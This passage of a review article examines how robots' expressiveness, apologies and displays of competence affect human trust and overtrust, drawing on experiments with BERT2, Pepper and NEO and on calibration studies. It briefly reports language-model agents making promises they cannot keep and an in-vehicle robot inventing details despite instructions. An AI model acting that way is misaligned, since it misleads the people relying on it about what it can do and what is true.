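The result also depends on the robot being able to hold a conversation. When Heron and Lau included the five failed sessions, their estimate of the responsive robot's advantage fell from about 15 and 13 points on the two questionnaires to about 7 on both, and the true difference could have been zero. A robot that can't understand people can't respond to their feelings, and encouraging remarks don't make up for that. Heron and Lau point out that excluding those sessions could have exaggerated the effect, because the robot's manner might have influenced how well the conversations went.

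The study shows that an autonomous robot can make people trust it more by being attentive. But Heron and Lau measured trust only with questionnaires. They could have learned more about behaviour from the second task, where Misty didn't have the answer and people were free to ignore its suggestions. If people had followed more of the responsive robot's suggestions, including poor ones, that would have been much stronger evidence of overtrust.

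### Care and competence compared

Displays of care often make people like a robot more. Sarkar and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which gestures and greater expressiveness made people like robots more and feel more interested in future contact with them, even though the robots' mistakes had interfered with the task. But liking a robot doesn't necessarily make people do what it suggests.

Boos and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a robot advised people on which of two charities to give money to. People who liked the robot, or believed it was trustworthy, showed less reactance, which is resistance to being told what to do. Believing it was trustworthy also made people more likely to follow its suggestions, but no such effect is reported for liking it. If this is generally true, a display of care mostly removes people's resistance to advice, and they still need a reason to follow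 it. However, the participants had no reason to prefer either charity, so they lost nothing by following the robot. People might need more persuading when a mistake would hurt them.

A caring manner doesn't affect everyone in the same way. *Reflecting the Self* (2026) compared older adults' opinions of empathic and cold assistive robots. How humanlike they found the robot depended strongly on how much they felt it recognised them as individuals. Once the researchers accounted for that feeling, whether the robot was empathic or cold made no detectable difference. Programming a robot to express empathy may therefore achieve little if the person doesn't feel the empathy is meant for them.

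A robot's appearance can affect people even when its communication style doesn't. *A study on the influence of service robots' level of anthropomorphism* compared a humanlike robot concierge with a tablet. People found the robot warmer and said they were more likely to follow its recommendation, but its communication style had no significant effect. The difference between robot and tablet explained only about 4% of the variation in people's answers, which were about what they would do, not what they had done.

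Some of the evidence for displays of competence is more direct. In the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, twice as many people followed the robot when it added that it knew the closest exit, although its directions were no better. Holbrook found that people who thought the robot more intelligent gave in to it more often. This also suggests that perceived competence matters, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers measured people's opinions of the robot's intelligence without trying to change them.

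*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* varied a robot's actual competence rather than its display of competence. It used videos of a robot guessing which of three shells hid an object. The "competent" robot was right three times out of four and the "incompetent" one only once, so someone who trusts the first robot more has learned something true about it. To study a display of competence, researchers would have to keep the number of right guesses the same and change only how sure the robot sounded.

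None of the experiments described so far gave everyone the same wrong advice and changed only how concerned the robot seemed. Holbrook's second experiment comes closest, since all three robots were equally unreliable. But the humanoid used its face and gestures mainly to react to people's choices rather than to show concern, and it also differed from the text box in voice and appearance. Ghazali and colleagues changed only the face, but they counted requests for advice rather than measuring whether people followed bad advice.

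A variation on the drone task could settle the question. One robot could sound worried about the participant, another sure of itself and a third flat, with all three giving equally random opinions. If people gave in more often to the worried-sounding robot, researchers could check whether they thought it was more accurate or just found it harder to contradict. The answer would matter for design because showing people a robot's real error rate could correct a false belief about its accuracy, but might do little for someone who knows the robot is probably wrong and doesn't want to hurt its feelings.

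### What the combined studies show

Researchers often say that a robot's performance affects trust more than its appearance does. They usually cite *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), which averaged the effects found in 10 correlational studies and 11 experiments.

In the correlational studies, trust had an average correlation of 0.34 with the robot's performance, such as its reliability or failure rate, but only 0.03 with the robot's other attributes. Based on the squares of these correlations, performance could account for about 12% of the variation in trust, and the other attributes for about 0.1%.

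In the experiments, by contrast, performance affected trust only a little more than attributes did. The average effect was 0.71 standard deviations for performance and 0.47 for attributes. With an effect of 0.71, a random person from a group with a better-performing robot would report more trust than a random person from a group with a worse one about 69% of the time. With an effect of 0.47, the figure is about 63%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

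Even this small lead is uncertain, because the performance figure comes from two experiments and the attributes figure from eight. "Attributes" is also a broad category, covering a robot's personality and how close it is to people, as well as how human it looks. And the toy-car experiment with Baxter suggests that performance doesn't always affect trust.

All of the studies in this meta-analysis date from 2010 or earlier, and Hancock's group set out to expand on it in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). Hancock and colleagues noted in 2011 that researchers had measured trust in robots almost entirely by asking people about it once, after the interaction. Adding more studies of this kind can make the averages more precise, but it can't show what people do.

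*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Overall, humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect on how people responded to robots. But most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, and there was no positive effect on task performance. Humanlike features helped most consistently when the robot's job was social, which fits Holbrook's finding that they added little when the task was to identify images.

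In a theoretical analysis described in Universität Potsdam's press release *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?* (2026), Katharina Kühne and her colleagues argue that people's acceptance of humanoids depends on voice, touch and movement as well as performance. They say people respond best to a moderate degree of human likeness, and that too much can backfire if the robot doesn't live up to the expectations it creates.

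For overtrust, whether the trust is justified matters more than whether performance or appearance has the larger effect. Fewer mistakes are a good reason to trust a robot more, but a pleasant personality or appearance isn't. An effect of 0.47 standard deviations is large enough to be a concern, but most of the studies behind it didn't record whether anyone followed the robot's advice, let alone whether the advice was wrong.

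## Does an expressive robot keep people's trust after a mistake?

Most of the experiments on faces and gestures ended before people had found out whether the robot worked well. People who live or work with a robot will eventually see it fail, and that failure may be the best evidence they get about how reliable it is. If a sad face or an apology persuades them to disregard the failure, they may keep relying on the robot when they should stop.

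Expressiveness might help a robot keep people's trust after an error, or it might make them lose more of it. People who like a robot, or think it means well, may treat a failure as an honest slip and carry on as before. This would fit Lee and See's report that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on performance. But a robot that nods and makes eye contact also seems to understand what is going on, so people may expect more of it and be more disappointed when it fails.

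To compare the hypotheses, researchers need to measure how much people trust an expressive robot and a plain one, each with and without an error. Suppose people's trust is 80 out of 100 for the expressive robot and 60 for the plain one, and an error lowers both by 20 points. People still trust the expressive robot more (60 compared with 40), but its expressions haven't reduced the loss of trust. If the error instead lowered trust in the expressive robot by 30 points, expressiveness would have increased the loss, and people would still trust that robot more (50 compared with 40). So even if the second hypothesis is right, people could overtrust an expressive robot more than a plain one after both have made an error.

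### A sad face and a dropped egg

In *Believing in BERT* (2016), Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues asked 21 people to choose a kitchen assistant from three candidates. All three were the same robot, BERT2, which has a humanoid upper body and a digital face. It handed each person polystyrene eggs for a pretend omelette.

Candidate A was silent and made no mistakes. Candidate B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried again with its palm facing up. Candidate C also dropped an egg and tried again, but it could talk. It asked people whether they were ready for each egg. After the drop, it apologised, showed exaggerated sadness and told them it would try something different.

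| | A: silent, no error | B: silent, dropped an egg | C: expressive, dropped an egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose it for the job | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Average trust (out of 5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |

People trusted the silent robot significantly less when it dropped an egg, but they trusted the expressive robot that dropped an egg about as much as the silent one that didn't. When choosing between those two for the job, 15 of the 21 people picked the expressive robot, even though working with it took about 50% longer and its speech recognition had problems in at least nine of the 21 sessions. This preference is a little uncertain, because a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would appear about 8% of the time if people were equally likely to choose either robot.

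Expressiveness seems to have limited the loss of trust, but the results can't confirm this because no participant met an expressive robot that made no mistakes. People might have trusted that robot even more, which would mean that dropping the egg reduced trust in the expressive robot too. The sad face also came with a voice, an apology, a warning and a series of questions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the face. One participant liked the voice because it "stopped me wondering what was happening next". With the silent robots, this person felt nervous about when to hold out a hand.

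People who chose the clumsy robot didn't necessarily overtrust it. Everyone had seen it drop the egg, the egg was polystyrene and didn't break, and people may reasonably put up with some clumsiness in a pleasant assistant. Two who chose it said they would reconsider for a job at work instead of at home. The trust ratings are more worrying, because C had dropped one of its four eggs and A had dropped none. But Hamacher and colleagues asked only how much people would trust each robot, without specifying a task.

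The sad face affected some people. At least six visibly reacted, and three seemed to copy the expression. One man said, "In later tasks, I think I would be even more forgiving". At the end, C asked whether it had got the job. A woman who preferred A told C that it had, and another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. The man who expected to be more forgiving felt bad about saying no because the robot's face looked really sad, but the robot wasn't programmed to react to his answer.

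These people found the robot hard to disappoint, even though they weren't misjudging how often it dropped eggs. That reluctance could lead someone to comply with a robot they don't trust. Hamacher and colleagues also worry that people might lie to a robot to spare its feelings. If a robot's job is to check that an older person has taken their medicine, a face that makes it hard to admit to a missed dose could be dangerous.

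### Humanlike advisers that get worse

Experiments with on-screen advisers provide more evidence for cushioning. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) describes three experiments in which people got advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. People lost less trust in the more humanlike advisers, especially when there was more uncertainty. The researchers call this "trust resilience".

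People's trust should have fallen here because the advice was getting worse, although resilience is normally a good thing. Those who kept trusting a humanlike adviser may have been slower to correct their opinion of it. Or people may have given up on the computer too early, and their trust in the avatar may have been closer to the right level. Finding out would require comparing people's trust with how often each adviser was right at each stage.

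The effect may also be hard to reproduce. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The share of correct advice fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently between advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Law, Følstad and van As (2022), in *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, also question whether a humanlike manner affects trust. They found that people trusted a chatbot less after a conversation with it went wrong, but didn't carry that lower trust over to the next task.

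### When Pepper starts interrupting

Ewart de Visser and Frank Krueger, who both worked on the original resilience experiments, later helped run a study that suggests the opposite. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when Pepper, a humanoid robot, stops behaving properly.

Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* gives the fullest description of the procedure. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a motionless Pepper that gave none of these signals but otherwise said the same things.

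Each man had three interactions with the robot. The first was four minutes of small talk about subjects like travel or superpowers. In the second, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose which of three items would be most useful, and Pepper argued for one he hadn't chosen. In the third, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could then change his ranking. Pepper stayed on topic and argued sensibly in the first two interactions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

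The researchers recorded brain activity with a forehead sensor, took saliva samples at three points to measure the hormone oxytocin, and surveyed the men about trust after each interaction. They also counted how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion, which fell by more than half when Pepper began making errors. Reported trust also fell, whichever version of Pepper the men had met.

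Accounts of the study differ on whether trust fell further for the expressive robot. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, it fell "faster and more dramatically". But the researchers measured trust only once after the errors began, so they couldn't tell how fast it fell. Drexel University reports a sharp drop for both robots, and adds that people's behavior reflected the drop only with the expressive one. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe their own results more cautiously in the text than in the headline. They write that errors damaged trust and influence "whether or not the robot was expressive", and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded.

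In the journal article's abstract, Topoglu and colleagues write that expressiveness "amplified these effects" and can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. However, the evidence they give there is stronger brain activity and a closer link between brain and hormones, not a larger fall in trust. Topoglu's doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (2026), summarises the results in much the same way. The study is good evidence that people react differently to an expressive robot's errors, but weak evidence that they lose more trust in it.

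### Brain activity and oxytocin

The argument that expressiveness makes errors more damaging to trust depends on a chain of correlations. When the expressive Pepper misbehaved, activity rose in two areas at the front of the brain. One responds to broken expectations, and the other helps people work out what someone else intends. Men whose two areas worked together more closely had higher oxytocin, those with higher oxytocin trusted Pepper less, and those who trusted it less changed fewer decisions. The researchers found the whole chain only among men who met the expressive robot. They think these men took its errors as a breach of manners, while the others took the same errors as a technical fault.

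Krueger calls these analyses exploratory, meaning the researchers were looking for patterns rather than testing a prediction. Each group had only about 25 men. In a group that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a link that just reached significance in one group and just missed it in the other could be almost equally strong in both. The correlations also don't show what caused what. Some men might have found Pepper especially annoying, and that alone could have raised their oxytocin and lowered their trust.

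The researchers were surprised that oxytocin, popularly known as the love hormone, rose when the robot misbehaved. They suggest that the hormone makes people more alert to a partner who breaks social rules. Stress is a simpler explanation. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* cites several studies in which oxytocin rose with stress. In its own experiment, oxytocin fell in people who interacted with PARO, a furry robot seal, and those with the lowest levels were most willing to meet it again. A robot that keeps interrupting is probably stressful whether or not it nods, and Drexel reports that oxytocin rose with both versions of Pepper.

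Brain activity is also hard to interpret, because the same kind of signal can accompany either more trust or less. In another of Topoglu's experiments, people did mental tasks with a robot, and activity at the front of the brain was higher when the robot worked properly. Topoglu interprets the higher activity in that setting as a sign of engagement with the task.

Pepper made its errors in the last interaction, so participants' tiredness could also have affected the results. The researchers checked this with further analyses in which the order varied. They found a similar pattern but describe the support as small.

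### Ignoring a bad argument

The drop in Pepper's influence is easier to interpret than the hormone results, but it doesn't measure trust alone. Pepper's errors included giving illogical reasons for its suggestions, and people can reject a bad argument without losing trust in the robot that made it. The researchers could have tested for lost trust by having Pepper make errors first and then argue sensibly again. If people still ignored its suggestions, lost trust would be the likely cause.

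There was also no right way to rank the paintings, and the island scenario was imaginary, so the men lost nothing whether they ignored Pepper or went along with it. The experiment therefore can't show whether people trusted Pepper too much before the errors or too little afterwards.

All the participants were young men, and they met only one kind of robot. The hidden operator is another limitation. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* points out that researchers rarely study how trust forms with fully autonomous robots. An autonomous Pepper might nod at the wrong moments, so people might never take it for an attentive listener.

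Krueger presents the result as a trade-off for designers, in which expressiveness makes a robot more engaging but makes trust in it more fragile. But if an expressive face does make people lose more trust after an error, it might reduce overtrust and protect them from a failing robot, as long as they notice the error. Pepper's interruptions were obvious, but it would be much harder to notice that a robot had calmly handed over the wrong pills.

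### What an apology restores

Pepper never apologised, and Ayaz and colleagues say they want to test apologies next. Other researchers have already studied trust repair, which is any attempt to restore trust after an error.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students at Virginia Tech work with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. In one task, it fetched foam bricks for a wall the students were building, and in the other, it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face, then failed, and finally showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, which was 65.3 before the students worked with the robot.

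| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, trust fell by 19.5 points and then rose by 8.6, a recovery of 44%. In the counting task, the recovery was 38%. Everyone saw the sad face and heard the apology, so it's unclear how much of the recovery the face and apology caused. Trust may have risen anyway once the first annoyance passed. People also answered the same 14 questions before and after the apology, which may have led them to think their answers were supposed to change.

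The recovery was strongest on questions about how friendly the robot was and how well it communicated. In the fetching task, these scores returned to the high 70s, while scores for competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. That smaller rise matters more for overtrust. The apology gave people a reason to rate the robot's communication more highly, but no new evidence that it was better at fetching bricks.

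Answers on this questionnaire represent how much of the time the robot behaves in a certain way. After one success and one failure, a competence score in the low 50s was close to the robot's actual record, and the score rose away from that record after the apology. But two attempts are weak evidence of a robot's long-run reliability, so the higher score could still have been more accurate.

Apologies may not work on everyone. Naderi and colleagues looked separately at the five people who began with the most positive attitudes to robots and the five who began with the most negative. The enthusiasts' trust didn't rise after the apologies. The sceptics' trust fell further after the first apology and recovered a little after the second. Groups of five are too small to prove much, but the sceptics' reasons make sense. Several said that on a noisy, hurried building site, they would rather the robot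 fixed the problem than apologised.

After one failure and apology, 90% of people would have given the robot another chance at a similar task. After a second, 63% would have. People who had given up on the robot tended to say that two errors in two simple tasks were too many. Some of those still willing to use it said that the apology justified one more try.

Esterwood and Robert, in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, also found that what a robot says after an error affects its apparent character more than its apparent ability. They had 164 people check boxes that a virtual robot picked out in a factory. It picked the wrong box three times out of ten, and each time it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. Promises made it seem the most benevolent, and explanations made it seem the most honest and principled. None of the four responses made it seem significantly more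 able than the others did. The study didn't include a robot that said nothing after a mistake, so it can't show whether any of the responses was better than silence.

The robot was either a humanoid like Pepper or a mechanical arm, and its form changed how its words affected people's view of its integrity. Promises tended to work well for the arm but worst of all for the humanoid. Perhaps people expect a humanlike robot to keep its promises, and this one broke its promise twice. However, the differences between particular pairs of groups weren't statistically significant, and these were early results from a larger study. Esterwood and Robert wrote *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* because researchers still largely didn't know whether such strategies work for robots. They blamed this mainly on how scattered the research was.

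### Apologising just before asking for trust

The timing of a robot's apology may matter as much as whether it apologises at all. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette and colleagues analysed the choices of 319 people who followed a virtual robot to a meeting room and then had 30 seconds to escape from a simulated fire. The robot had arms and signs but no face, and communicated through speech bubbles. In the fire, 71% of people followed the robot if it had taken a direct route to the meeting room, compared with 24% if it had taken a roundabout route and said nothing about it.

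Some people got an apology or a promise as soon as they reached the meeting room. Others got one during the fire, when they had to decide whether to follow the robot again. The late promise was "I promise to be a better guide this time." In *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) report that, with apologies and promises combined, 40% of people followed the robot after an early message and 79% after a late one. People who got a late message were at least as willing to follow the robot as if it had never taken the roundabout route.

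Robinette and colleagues conclude that early messages don't work, but their groups were small. In the analysis, only 25 people got the early promise and 34 got the early apology. If we combine these two groups and compare them with the people who got no message, a gap as large as the one between 40% and 24% would appear by chance only about 6% of the time. An early message may well have helped a little.

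The 79% figure probably overstates the effect of the late messages, because the researchers excluded everyone who couldn't remember what the robot had said. This removed nearly half the people who got a late apology or promise, but hardly anyone from the groups that got no message. If the excluded people behaved like those who got no message, about 55% of everyone given a late message would have followed the robot, which is still more than double the 24% who followed it without one.

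Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment with new participants and got a similar result: 23% followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. They excluded even more people this time, because 234 of the 558 couldn't remember the message. When they removed the emergency and just asked people to leave the building, 42% followed the robot after an early message and 50% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

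It isn't clear why late messages work better. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" means little because there may never be a next time, while a promise about "this time" is concrete. People may also forget an early message by the time of the fire. In between, they answered a question about whether the robot had guided them well, which may have fixed its failure in their minds. When Nayyar and Wagner shortened this part of the experiment, more people followed the robot after an early message (33%) and fewer after a late one (58%). Both changes are consistent with people gradually forgetting apologies and mistakes, but both could be due to chance.

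Robinette and colleagues advise that a robot should wait to apologize until it next needs someone's trust. That is good advice if the robot has fixed its problem. Otherwise, the apology is likely to make people trust the robot too much, because it comes just when they most need to remember the mistake. The virtual robot offered no evidence that it had become a better guide. It also persuaded people by telling them "This exit is closer", when its exit was about as far away as the marked one.

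### When forgiveness becomes overtrust

The visitor from the earlier example can follow a robot out of a building or find the way alone. A wrong turn is a loss of 100 units and going alone is a loss of 10, so following makes sense only if the chance of a wrong turn is below 10%. This time, the visitor thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot is a good one, which takes a wrong turn 5% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is a bad one, which does so 30% of the time. The overall chance of a wrong turn is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so the visitor follows.

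The robot takes a wrong turn. A bad robot is six times as likely to do that as a good one, so the visitor should now put the chance that the robot is bad at 40% (0.03 ÷ 0.075). The chance of another wrong turn rises to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 15%, so the visitor should go alone.

Then the robot looks sad and apologises. If the manufacturer programs good and bad robots alike to apologise after every error, the apology doesn't help the visitor tell which kind this one is, so their estimate of its chance of failing should stay at 15%. If the apology moves them to return to their original estimate of 7.5%, they will follow the robot and lose an average of 5 units more than they would by going alone. This is overtrust, because they have underestimated how likely the robot is to fail.

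An apology can be good evidence that a robot is reliable if better robots apologise for more of their errors. Suppose good robots notice and apologise for 90% of their errors and bad ones for only 30%. After an apology, the chance that the robot is bad falls from 40% to about 18%, and the chance of another wrong turn falls to about 9.5%, just low enough to justify following. People may assume something like this when a robot apologises, since a person who notices a mistake is better placed to avoid repeating it. BERT seemed to know that it had dropped an egg because it was following a program written for the experiment. Manufacturers can also add an apology much more cheaply than they can make a robot reliable.

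An apology may also make refusing the robot feel unkind, so that people go along with it even if they think it is just as likely to make another mistake. Robinette and colleagues recorded people's choices and whether they said they had trusted the robot, but neither measure shows how likely people thought another mistake was.

### Clumsy errors and rude ones

Both hypotheses may be right, but about different errors. BERT was clumsy, and people expect an apology and a sad face from someone who has just dropped an egg. Pepper's interruption was rude, and it may have seemed ruder from a robot that had been nodding and making eye contact than from one that had sat still. According to Esterwood and Robert, earlier experiments on robots found that apologies worked better after failures of ability, while denials worked better after failures of integrity. A guide robot that takes a wrong turn is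 clumsy rather than rude, so its expressions might reduce the loss of trust in the kind of situation where keeping that trust is most dangerous.

Another difference between the two robots is that BERT apologised and Pepper didn't, which could explain the different results even if their faces had no effect. In experiments by de Visser and colleagues, adding humanlike trust repair largely removed the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human, so what an adviser does after an error may matter more than how human it seems.

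The stakes were low in nearly all of these studies. People risked a polystyrene egg, a foam brick or a poor ranking of some paintings. Only the simulated fires involved greater danger, and that was to a character on a screen. In Georgia Tech's physical fire-alarm experiment, all 13 people in the main study who had seen the robot get lost still followed it, even though it hadn't apologized, so an apology could not have increased the number who followed.

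The experiments that combined a face with an apology mainly recorded opinions, such as how much people trusted BERT or whether they would give the four-legged robot another chance. The clearest evidence that an apology changes what people do comes from an experiment with a virtual robot that had no face. None of these experiments compared the same apology with and without a sad expression, so the effect of the face itself after an error is unknown.

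## How well does a humanoid robot's manner reflect what it can do?

The robot BERT2 looked sad after dropping an egg because programmers had put the drop and the sad face in the same program, but nobody can script a humanoid's whole day in a stranger's home. In many current humanoids, one system produces the speech and expressions, another moves the arms, and a remote operator takes over when a task is too hard. Such a robot can sound confident even if no part of it has estimated whether the task will go well.

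### Separate systems in one body

NEO, a home humanoid made by the company 1X, has all three. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch announcement, describes a built-in large language model that holds conversations, remembers earlier ones and suggests dishes based on the ingredients on the kitchen counter. According to DroneXL (2025), NEO's movements come from a different model, Redwood, which learned from recordings of people operating robots remotely. If NEO can't do a chore on its own, its owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it from a distance.

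*Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that 1X's chief designer shared a video of a NEO robot's head sitting above some books with no body attached. When someone asked the head to pick a film, it started playing *The Lord of the Rings* on the television. Since a head can do this without hands, a whole robot's fluent conversation is no evidence that its hands work.

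A robot's language model can also discuss almost any chore, including ones the robot has never practised, but the robot's movement skills are much less general. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes advanced robots that can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. A person who can explain how to carry a full pan has usually carried one, but this isn't true of a language model.

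Language models also make promises without checking whether they can keep them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies software agents that promise to do things they have no means of doing. Such a promise is faulty from the moment the agent makes it, unlike one that could have been kept but was broken. Those agents have no bodies, but a robot that says "I'll keep an eye on the stove" has the same problem if none of its programs can watch a stove.

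Telling the model about its limits may help, but instructions can't cover everything. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes an in-vehicle robot whose language model had background information about its role in an experiment. When people asked why it was there, it consistently made up details about the experiment and the researchers. The researchers instructed it not to, but they couldn't script all its answers because its job was to handle unexpected questions.

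### Carrying a hot pan

Suppose someone asks a humanoid robot to carry a pan of hot oil from the stove to the dining table. The table below shows how a typical design handles the request when the robot's expressions aren't connected to its movement system, as is typical. Real products differ, and makers could connect the two more closely.

| Step | What the person sees or hears | What the display is based on | What it leaves out |
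|---|---|---|---|
| The robot answers | "Sure, I'll bring it over!" | The words of the request and general knowledge about pans | How often this robot drops pans |
| It turns and nods | Attention and willingness | The direction of the person's voice | Anything about the pan |
| It grips the handle | A steady gaze | The position of the pan in the camera image | Whether the grip will hold |
| It walks to the table | A relaxed face | The fact that a task is under way | Signs of slipping from the hand, or of lost balance from the legs |
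| A remote operator takes over | The same face and voice | At most, a signal that someone has connected | The operator's own doubts |
| It puts the pan down | "All done!" | A signal that the movement program has finished | Whether oil spilled on the way |

During the walk, the robot may have useful information about the chance of failure that its face doesn't show. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, so they might detect a pan starting to slip. But according to Humanoid.guide's *1X NEO*, the lights around NEO's ears, which 1X calls "Emotive Ear Rings", signal attention and battery level, so they may not warn the owner about the pan.

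The robot's movements may be more informative than its face, because they come from the system that performs the task. A wobble is a real sign of trouble, but people can misread movements too. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot may hesitate because it is being cautious, giving way, changing its plan or failing.

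### A movement model's own confidence

Engineers could try to solve the problem by connecting the face to the movement model, so that the robot looks worried when the model is uncertain. This would help only if the model's uncertainty predicted failure. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, carried out the first study of whether such models' confidence matches how often they succeed, and found that it was miscalibrated. (A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.)

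*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested a robot-control model called OpenVLA on household-style tasks in simulation. At each step, OpenVLA makes seven choices about how to move and gives each option a probability, which can serve as a measure of confidence. It succeeded in 58 of 100 test attempts. In a random pair of one failed and one successful attempt, a useful measure of confidence would usually be lower for the failed one. OpenVLA's was lower only about 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

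A face connected to that signal would have looked about as confident before failures as before successes. This makes sense because the model learned by imitating demonstrations. A high probability means that the demonstrators usually moved this way in similar situations, not that the movement will work. As Godwin points out, a robot can keep issuing confident actions after its hand has missed the object.

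But OpenVLA's internal state did contain some information about failure. Godwin trained a simple add-on to read it, and the add-on ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time. OpenVLA is a research model from 2024, and the models in commercial humanoids may give better warning of failure. Still, makers who want a robot's face to show accurately how likely it is to fail have to do more than connect the face to whatever number the movement model produces.

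### What a confident look is worth

Suppose a robot succeeds at 70% of its tasks and looks confident before a share *c* of its successes and the same share *c* of its failures. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it will succeed, given that it looks confident, is:

0.7*c* ÷ (0.7*c* + 0.3*c*) = 0.7

The *c* cancels out, so how often the robot looks confident makes no difference. Someone who knows it succeeds 70% of the time should still expect a 70% chance of success after seeing its face.

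People are used to human faces, though, which often carry information. Suppose the owner assumes that a confident look is three times as likely before a success as before a failure. A confident look then raises the owner's estimated odds of success from 7:3 to 21:3, so the owner thinks the chance of failure is 12.5% when it is really 30%.

This could easily change the owner's decision about the hot pan. Suppose a spill is a loss of 100 units and carrying the pan oneself is a loss of 20. Handing it over makes sense only if the chance of a spill is below 20%. The owner thinks the chance is 12.5%, so they hand it over. The real chance is 30%, which makes the expected loss 30 units, 10 more than if they had carried the pan themselves. The robot's face caused this overtrust without giving any false information about the pan.

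A robot with several expressive features could mislead people even more. If the owner also counts a steady voice and a nod as separate evidence, each as strong as the look, the odds become 63 to 1 and the estimate rises above 98%. But the same software may have produced all three, in which case they are no more informative together than the look alone.

An uninformative display can also cause too little trust. If the robot looks hesitant, and the owner thinks that look is three times as likely before a failure as before a success, their estimate of the chance of success falls to about 44%. They might then refuse help that was worth having. Makers probably worry more about this mistake than about too much trust, because few people would pay $20,000 for a robot that looks nervous.

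The factor of three is an assumption. In Holbrook's drone experiment, a face and gestures made people only slightly more likely to give in to the robot than a text box did, so the real factor may be close to one for some tasks. To estimate it, researchers would have to ask people, before and after they see the robot's expression, how likely a particular attempt is to succeed.

Experience should eventually correct the owner's mistake. If the robot fails 30% of the time, an owner has only about a 4% chance of seeing two or fewer failures in 20 attempts, so most owners would soon notice that 87.5% was too high. But about one owner in six would see the robot succeed on its first five attempts (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), which would seem to confirm that its confident look reflected its ability. Someone meeting the robot for the first time has no record of its performance to check that look against.

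### Faces and personalities on sale in 2026

Some makers present expression as the main attraction. *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (Vătu, 2026) reports that the Yansyn-X2, made by the Chinese company Yanxi Technology, can cry during an emotional conversation. *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt* (PCWPlus, 2026) describes a demonstration in Shanghai in which someone asked the robot whether it could cry. A few seconds later, its face turned sad and a single tear appeared. A person's tears are usually some evidence of distress, but the robot produced this one in response to a question.

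At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, the company Noetix showed a robot that has realistic skin and can blow kisses on command. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji reports in *9.9万起！蔡明同款仿生机器人亮相* (2026) that the basic version costs about 99,000 yuan and the top version over 130,000. A salesperson said the versions differed mainly in how flexible and subtle their facial expressions were. The company suggests using the robot to guide hospital visitors, and staff said its lifelike form would make it warmer than ordinary guide robots. A hospital that paid roughly a third more would therefore get a more expressive guide, but not necessarily one that gave more accurate directions.

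*China debuts world's first biomimetic AI robot* (Thu Thao, 2026) reports that Moya, a robot from the Shanghai company DroidUp, smiles, nods and makes eye contact. Moya also has warm skin, and TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* gives an expected price of 1.2 million yuan (about $173,000). UBTech's U1 has silicone skin and what its maker calls emotional AI, and The Star's *UBTech's lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship arriving in homes across China* (2026) describes it as a companion. In eWeek's *100+ Chinese Humanoid Robots Sing, Flip, and Talk, Stirring Awe and Unease*, a representative of the Chinese maker AGIBOT said a robot "would be like a friend", with a personality that customers could choose, and could teach children and older adults.

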